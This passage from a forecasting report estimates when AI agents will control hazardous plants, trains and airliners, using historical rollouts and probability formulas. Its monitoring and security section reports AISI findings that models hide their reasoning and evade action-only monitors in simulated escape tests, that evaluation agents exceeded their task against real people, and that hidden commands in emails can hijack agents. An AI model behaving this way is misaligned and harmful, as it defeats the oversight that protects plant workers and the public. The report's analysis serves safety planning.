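The butadiene column at Yokkaichi gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The project took 17 months to reach closed loop, of which about 11 went on engineering and six on the advisory trial. If AI speeds up the engineering time $e$ by a factor $k$ but leaves the trial time $w$ unchanged, the project takes

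$$T=w+\frac{e}{k}=6+\frac{11}{2}=11.5\ \text{months}$$

at twice the speed. Even with instant engineering it would take six months. METR measured improvement in models, not the speed of plant engineers, so the factor of two is only an illustration.

Projects with more physical work would gain less from AI. AI might have planned the conversion of Paris's Line 1 better, but engineers would still have had only three hours a night on the track.

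AI could shorten approval by preparing better evidence. It can search for combinations of failures, run simulations and write mathematical proofs that code meets its specification. Narayanan and Kapoor note that engineers already use such proofs to check code written by AI. This approach works best when the agent writes a conventional controller, which engineers can examine and approve by established methods. The plant would get its automation sooner without giving the agent authority over the running process.

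Some forecasters expect much more than a doubling. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps making better AI, could be less than a year away. The AI Futures Project also expects a superintelligent system to help cut through bureaucracy. The history of refineries, railways and aviation can't rule this out, because none of the machines in those industries could argue for its own approval.

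Forecasts of technical ability have also poorly predicted how society responds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures Project, predicted AI's progress remarkably well in his 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like*. His predictions about its social effects were much less successful, according to a guide from AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter.

### Errors that are hard to bound

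METR rates a model by the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes an expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks. The uncertainty was large, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the test tasks were still hard for the model. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models were also getting harder to measure.

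An even chance of success is useful to a programmer, who can try again. A furnace needs something much better. Suppose an agent makes serious mistakes at a constant rate and has an even chance of completing a task of $H$ hours. The longest task it completes 99.9 per cent of the time is then

$$t=H\,\frac{\ln 0.999}{\ln 0.5}\approx\frac{H}{690}.$$

For $H=12$, that is about one minute. To complete an eight-hour shift with the same reliability, the agent would need an $H$ of about 5,500 hours, or nearly nine doublings. Cotra gives a long-run pace of a little less than two doublings a year. At seven months per doubling, this would take about five years from early 2026, or about two and a half years at twice that pace. Real mistakes do not come at a constant rate, and software tasks differ from running a furnace, but the calculation shows how faster research could shorten development time.

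The owner would still have to show that the agent was that reliable. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 shifts takes 3,000 shifts without a failure. One plant running three shifts a day would need nearly three years, while 100 plants using the same agent could do it in ten days.

Sharing a model also weakens that evidence. Suppose 200 plants use one agent, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, one plant fails about every five years. If they all come from a shared flaw that something like a faulty update or an unusual date triggers everywhere at once, all 200 plants fail together about once every 1,000 years. The average number of failures per year is the same, but an insurer or a regulator would find the second pattern much harder to accept. A year without failures at 200 plants would also provide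 little more evidence about that flaw than a year without failures at one.

An agent can also act confidently on a guess. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions a week and lacks a necessary fact in ten of them. If it guesses in 60 per cent of those cases instead of reporting that the fact is missing, it will act on a guess about six times a week. At 4 per cent, it would do so about once every two and a half weeks. These rates are invented, but a plant could measure the real ones by giving candidate agents questions they cannot answer, and use the results to help choose one.

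Agents also change much faster than anyone can gather such evidence. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that rate, a plant that spent three years testing one version would finish about 14 releases behind, and faster AI research widens that gap. Even a desk review takes time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the risks from the company's models as of 15 July and appeared in November. The owner can keep the tested version if the supplier still supports it, but then loses the cheap improvements that made the agent attractive.

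### Monitoring and security

Supervisors at plants trust operators partly because they can ask them why they did something. Developers try to check agents in a similar way, by having another AI model review an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, says this method is becoming less reliable.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They can also better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some properties that make monitoring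 possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

A furnace's cut-off responds to temperature, so it works regardless of what the agent was thinking. Weaker monitoring is a more serious problem for an agent that can also edit maintenance records, write code and send messages, because no single instrument can show that all of those actions are safe. Owners therefore have a reason to grant agents less authority and keep an operator on site for longer.

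AISI gave agents overly broad internet access for a cybersecurity evaluation, and in a small number of runs they went beyond the task and took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they ran. A plant that gave an agent similarly broad access to its control network might not have time to pause.

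An outsider may also take control of an agent through the material it reads. A language model receives both instructions and data as text, so an attacker could hide a command in a maintenance report or an email. Safeguards have improved. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute's testers went from needing minutes to needing several hours, between model generations, to find a general way round a model's safety rules. The testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

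A plant can reduce this risk by separating its control system from outside networks. That removes much of the advantage of digital valves, because an agent on an outside network can no longer operate them. Owners may give machines authority over network defence sooner, since an attack can spread before a person reads the alert. Cutting a suspicious connection is also closer to a protection function than to running the process.

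### Authority that nobody decided to give

An agent in advisory mode has no operational authority as long as people judge its advice for themselves. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice over other evidence, suggest that people often don't do this.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65 per cent of the time.

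Professionals make the same kind of mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
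| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when given a wrong suggestion. Control-room operators may do better because they can watch how the process responds, or worse because they have to judge advice all day and may see a wrong recommendation only once a month.

If an agent gave eight bad recommendations in a shift and the operator accepted them at the students' rate of 65 per cent, about five would take effect despite the approval step. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that requiring a person to approve every action will usually either lead that person to approve actions without real scrutiny or lose out to a cheaper and less safe arrangement.

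The site clock can therefore stop long before the company's procedures reflect it. Operators' rejection rate is a poor guide to when this happens, because they should reject very few of a good agent's recommendations. A plant could find out whether the agent is already making the decisions by inserting deliberately wrong recommendations into simulator sessions and checking whether operators accept nearly all of them.

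Agents can also gain influence through the software they maintain. A refinery might let an agent update the program that converts laboratory results into settings for an optimiser. The agent isn't allowed to move valves, but if it gets a conversion factor wrong, the optimiser will set them incorrectly. The fault behind the Fort Totten crash in Washington also began with maintenance work.

Companies can limit this by giving an agent only the access it needs and having someone review every change to software that feeds the control system. That reviewer is also subject to automation bias, and has more to review as agents write more code. None of the four clocks would record this kind of handover, because it involves no trial, approval or first day of service.

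## How soon will AI agents gain operational authority?

AI agents will probably be changing set points without approval at ten or more hazardous plants by the end of 2035, but probably not by the end of 2030. An agent is much less likely by 2035 to run a process unit that nobody is assigned to watch, or to control passenger trains or airliners. These are this report's own estimates, starting from how long earlier handovers took. They could easily be wrong, because the record is short and people have often misjudged how fast automation would spread.

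### How earlier forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer on every unit of a modern refinery in "ten years or so" | 1959 | Plants were still far from this in 1965 |
| Automatic trains throughout the London Underground in 20 to 30 years | 1963 | At least two lines are still manual |
| No dynamic optimisation of chemical plants before 1972 | 1964 | Shell first used predictive control in 1973 |
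| 2,200 km of unattended metro by 2025 | 2016 | Passed in 2023 |
| About 3,000 km of unattended metro by 2023 | 2019 | 2,279 km in 2023, and 3,000 km in about 2025 |
| Airliners with one pilot by 2030, autonomous ones by 2035 | 2020 | In 2023 the expected dates moved to about 2035 and after 2050 |

The 1964 forecast by Theodore Williams of Monsanto is less exact than it looks, because he gave only an earliest date, and any year after 1972 would have fitted it equally well. Williams wanted computers to keep a plant on its most profitable path even while it was starting up, shutting down or recovering from an upset. According to Bennett, engineers' models of their plants were not accurate enough for this. Even with a good model, the controller would have been as complex as the plant, which was too much for the computers of the time. Predictive control achieved only part of what Williams described,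 since operators often still start plants by hand.

The metro forecasts are easier to check. In July 2016 UITP, the public transport association, estimated that the world would have 2,200 km of unattended metro by 2025, as Sadler (2016) reported in *Automated metros experience surge in global growth*. UITP also expected growth to be four times as fast over the next decade, according to the International Railway Journal. The world added about 500 km in the ten years to 2016 and roughly 2,500 km in the nine years after that, so even this forecast was too low.

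UITP then became too optimistic. In 2018 it expected slightly more than 2,300 km by 2025, according to *Around the world in 1000km of fully automated metros*. A year later it forecast that the total would triple by 2023, from 1,026 km. It based this forecast on confirmed projects, including 40 lines in mainland China totaling over 1,200 km. By UITP's later count, China had roughly 730 km in 2023, about a third of the world's unattended length, so it accounted for most of the shortfall. The world passed 3,000 km about two years later than forecast.

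Revised counts change these results only slightly, unless they also change the definition of a metro. UITP has since lowered its 2018 total from 1,026 km to 953 km, which makes growth up to 2023 look a little faster. But the narrower count by UITP and Roland Berger put the 2023 total at 1,686 km, still more than 500 km below the 2016 forecast with two years left before its deadline.

The aviation forecast went wrong much faster. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020) collected the plans of aviation companies, which expected large airliners to fly with a single pilot in 2030 and autonomously in 2035. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) moved single-pilot flight to about 2035 and autonomous AI to after 2050. The newer document reserves "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goals or intended use without outside control. This stricter definition may explain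 part of the delay to autonomous AI, but it doesn't explain the delay to single-pilot flight.

UITP's forecasts were off by about two years in either direction, probably because a metro line under construction already has a budget, contracts and an opening date. The aviation companies were predicting what they would be able to build and what regulators would allow. Forecasts about AI agents are more like the aviation forecasts, since few plants have announced a project with a date for giving an agent control. The table's six rows are too few to calculate a typical error, but they are a reason to distrust any single date.

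### Current timelines

EASA still uses the 2023 roadmap, in which it expected the first approvals of AI that assists people in 2025, followed by AI that acts under human supervision in about 2035. The 2035 group includes single-pilot airliners and "virtual co-controllers" that resolve conflicts between aircraft. More advanced automation would arrive gradually between 2035 and 2050. EASA calls the 2035 date "not a formal target but rather a prediction", based on what the main aviation companies expect.

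EASA's work has been delayed less than the companies' plans. The agency intended to issue guidance on advanced automation in 2024, then in 2025. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft covering operations where the human user is remote or absent. In both roadmaps, the agency planned to complete its AI policy by 2028.

The binding rules are at an earlier stage. Comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. At EASA's conference that month, one finalist in a competition for AI systems was a cockpit assistant that compares options for the crew, though its maker stressed that the pilot would still decide.

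EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that near-term uses of AI were likely to be "incremental rather than dramatic". It listed guidance, a rule proposal and research as milestones, but no approved product. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected early approvals for systems that warn of runway overruns, which would still leave the pilot to act, and then for systems that detect other aircraft.

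Single-pilot airliners have less support than the roadmap's date suggests. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. By contrast, the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) suggests that air taxis could be among the first passenger aircraft to fly without a pilot aboard who makes or supervises every decision.

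Since 2023, European technical rules have covered main-line trains that drive themselves under a driver's supervision. Engineers are still planning and testing driverless operation on main lines. RATP Dev cites a projection that the world's unattended metro network will double by 2030. Those trains will mostly follow programmed rules, so their growth shows how readily cities accept unattended trains, but it doesn't show when an AI agent will control one.

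Process plants have no comparable official timeline, partly because their regulators usually don't approve changes to controls in advance. The closest industry estimate is for office buildings, where Honeywell's technology chief expects people to stay in the loop for another two to three years. Forecasters who expect superintelligence within a year or so would put all of these dates much earlier, but they are mainly predicting what AI will be able to do.

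### Four events to forecast

A forecast is only useful if people can later agree whether it came true. Because vendors use the word "agent" loosely, the definitions below require evidence from a regulator, an independent auditor or a named plant owner, in addition to the vendor's claims.

| Event | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Ten plants | AI agents change set points without approval at ten or more hazardous plants, in ordinary production for at least six months | Learned controllers with fixed inputs and outputs; pilots; advice that operators carry out |
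| Unwatched unit | An agent runs a process unit at a hazardous plant for 30 days in a row while nobody, on site or at a remote centre, has the job of watching it | A unit with an empty control room but a remote operator |
| Certified protection | A regulator or accredited certifier accepts a learned model in a function that stops or limits a plant, train or aircraft by itself, and the function enters service | Warnings; functions in cars |
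| Trains or airliners | An agent changes the speed or route of passenger trains or airliners without approval, in regular service for at least six months | Programmed train control; autopilots that follow fixed rules |

A hazardous plant here means one that handles enough dangerous material to fall under special accident-prevention rules, such as the European Union's Seveso directive. The second event excludes remote operators because some gas and air-separation plants already run with nobody on site while staff monitor them from a distant centre. The third excludes cars because many already brake automatically using cameras and trained software.

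The fourth event includes agents in control rooms. A metro might let an agent hold trains at stations or reorder them after a delay, while conventional signalling still prevents collisions. That would resemble a refinery agent working behind an independent cut-off, and it is probably the easiest way for this event to happen.

### Ten plants, line by line

The calculation for the first event begins with the development time, $D$, which ends when an agent first enters ordinary service. Development took about three years in each of the two early process-plant projects with usable dates, and the median for all industries was about ten years. Either figure is a defensible starting point. The three-year projects involved plants that could stop safely, but their computers could do far less than an agent can.

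A speed factor, $k$, of 2 means that development takes half as long as it used to. METR's estimate for Anthropic's models was about 2. Plant engineering will probably speed up by less, but modern plants already have digital controls. Two is a reasonable central value, but it could be well off.

Going from the first plant to the tenth takes another $w$ years. The United States had one process-control computer in 1959 and about 400 in 1965. If the number grew by a steady percentage each year, it reached ten after 2.3 years. Imubit's learned controllers went from one in about 2019 to over 100 in 2026, so the same method gives 3.5 years. Both figures count machines rather than plants, so the calculation uses $w = 3$, which includes the six months of ordinary production that the definition requires.

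Finally, agents may never gain this kind of authority at enough plants for outsiders to confirm it. Owners may prefer agents that only write conventional controllers, or may keep successful projects secret. Assigning these possibilities a 15 per cent chance makes the chance of eventual success, $s$, 0.85. The 15 per cent is a judgement, with no good statistics to support it.

The probability that the event has happened $t$ years after the end of 2026 is then

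$$P=s\left(1-2^{-k(t-w)/D}\right),\qquad t>w.$$

The formula assumes that an agent has the same chance of entering service each year until it does, and a 50% chance of entering within $D/k$ years. Under this assumption, the standard deviation of the waiting times equals their average. The eight historical development times average 13 years with a standard deviation of 11, so the assumption is rough but not unreasonable.

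Take the ten-year starting point and a speed factor of 2. The end of 2035 is nine years away, and the roll-out uses three of them, which gives

$$P=0.85\times\left(1-2^{-2\times6/10}\right)\approx0.48.$$

The other combinations give these results:

| Starting point | Speed factor | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries, 10 years | 1 | 6% | 29% | 57% |
| All industries, 10 years | 2 | 11% | 48% | 76% |
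| All industries, 10 years | 5 | 25% | 74% | 85% |
| Process plants, 3 years | 1 | 18% | 64% | 83% |
| Process plants, 3 years | 2 | 31% | 80% | 85% |
| Process plants, 3 years | 5 | 58% | 85% | 85% |

Averaging the two rows for a speed factor of 2 gives 21, 64 and 80 per cent, which round to 20, 65 and 80.

The choice of past cases affects the 2035 estimate more than doubling the speed does. At the old pace, using only process plants instead of all industries raises the chance that agents gain operational authority by 2035 from 29 to 64 per cent. Doubling the speed for all industries raises it only to 48 per cent. By 2045, speed hardly affects the estimate based on process plants, and almost all the remaining doubt comes from the 15 per cent chance that agents never gain this authority.

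Several simplifications could bias the result. The formula ignores Honeywell's pilot at Borouge, which would make the estimate too low if that system is a true agent and close to ordinary service. It also assumes a three-year roll-out however fast AI improves, although a vendor with a good product might install it at many plants at once. The three-year starting point rests on only two projects from around 1960. If AI becomes capable enough to redesign plants and persuade regulators by itself, none of these inputs will be reliable.

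### Estimates for all four events

The same formula gives starting figures for the other events. Their speed factor is 1, because they depend more on proof, permission and staffing than on engineering.

| Event | Historical clock | Initial delay, $w$ | Median wait, $D$ | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten plants | Development | 3 years | 3 and 10 years | 20% | 65% | 80% |
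| Unwatched unit | Attendance | 4 years | 18 years | 2% | 15% | 45% |
| Certified protection | Development | 2 years | 10 years | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| Trains or airliners | Development of automatic landing | 4 years | 20 years | 2% | 15% | 35% |

The estimate for the unwatched unit counts from the end of 2030, by which time an agent may well have entered service under supervision. The median wait of 18 years already accounts for tasks that still have an operator, so the estimate omits the extra 15 per cent. The resulting probability is 18 per cent by 2035 and 44 per cent by 2045.

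Those figures could be too high or too low. Refineries still have operators 67 years after computers began controlling them, which suggests a longer wait. But the event requires only one unusually bold owner, and Rio Tinto removed its train crews after about a year of supervised running. The final estimates are therefore close to the calculated ones, but slightly more cautious for 2035. For 2030, the formula gives no chance, and the final estimate is 2 per cent to allow for an owner who moves much faster than expected.

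The certified protection function first needs an accepted method of approval. EASA aims to complete its AI policy in 2028, and ISO and IEC are working on a fuller specification for AI in safety functions, so the calculation starts in 2028. About 30 successful tests would support a claim to the lowest safety integrity level, so a developer might succeed with something simple, such as a camera that stops a machine when a person comes too close. The main objection is that a conventional sensor can often do the same job and is easier to approve.

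Trains account for most of the probability of the fourth event. For airliners alone, reasonable estimates are below 1 per cent by 2030, about 3 per cent by 2035 and 15 per cent by 2045. An airliner needs the agent to keep working until it lands, and EASA does not expect even supervised AI of this kind until about 2035. A metro can let an agent manage delays and stop the trains if the agent fails. Starting from the 20 years that automatic landing took may therefore be too pessimistic for trains, since London's automatic trains took only about two.

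### Signs that should change the estimates

The next table lists possible observations from the next few years and gives a rough revision for each, assuming nothing else important has changed.

| Observation | Estimate affected | Now | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, an agent has changed set points without approval for six months at one hazardous plant | Ten plants by 2030 | 20% | 45% |
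| No plant has done this by the end of 2028 | Ten plants by 2030 | 20% | 5% |
| Major property insurers stop covering damage caused by agents under ordinary policies | Ten plants by 2035 | 65% | 50% |
| An agent with control of a plant causes a fatal accident | Ten plants by 2035 | 65% | 40% |
| An owner abolishes the operator's post for an agent-run unit on night shifts | Unwatched unit by 2035 | 15% | 40% |
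| ISO and IEC publish a method for approving learned models in protection functions | Certified protection by 2035 | 35% | 50% |
| EASA proposes rules that let AI act on airliners without real-time supervision | Trains or airliners by 2045 | 35% | 45% |

The first two rows have to be consistent with each other, since one of them will come true. If $q$ is the chance that a plant meets the 2028 condition, today's estimate should be the average of the two revised ones:

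$$0.45q+0.05(1-q)=0.20,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=0.375.$$

The formula for the first event, averaged over the same two starting points, gives about a 36 per cent chance that a first agent will be in service by the end of 2028. The figures roughly agree, though the six-month requirement makes the condition slightly harder to meet.

Insurance would be especially informative because an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. A lower premium for a plant that uses an agent would be stronger evidence than a vendor's success story. An exclusion would be weaker evidence if insurers excluded every new technology until they had enough claims to set a price. An insurer that covers an agent only while a qualified person watches it would make the first event easier and the second harder.

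Staffing figures also need careful interpretation, because a refinery can reduce its control-room crew by merging control rooms or closing a unit. A change in the remaining operators' duties is more useful evidence. For example, an operator who used to watch one unit may now respond only when an agent calls. Even then, the second event has not happened if someone at a remote centre still has the job of watching the unit.

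The effect of a serious accident would depend on how well the plant could run without the agent, as the different outcomes for Washington's metro and the 737 MAX suggest. Most plants with agents will keep conventional controllers and operators, so switching the agent off will be easy. That makes it safer to try an agent, but it also means one serious accident could keep agents switched off for years.
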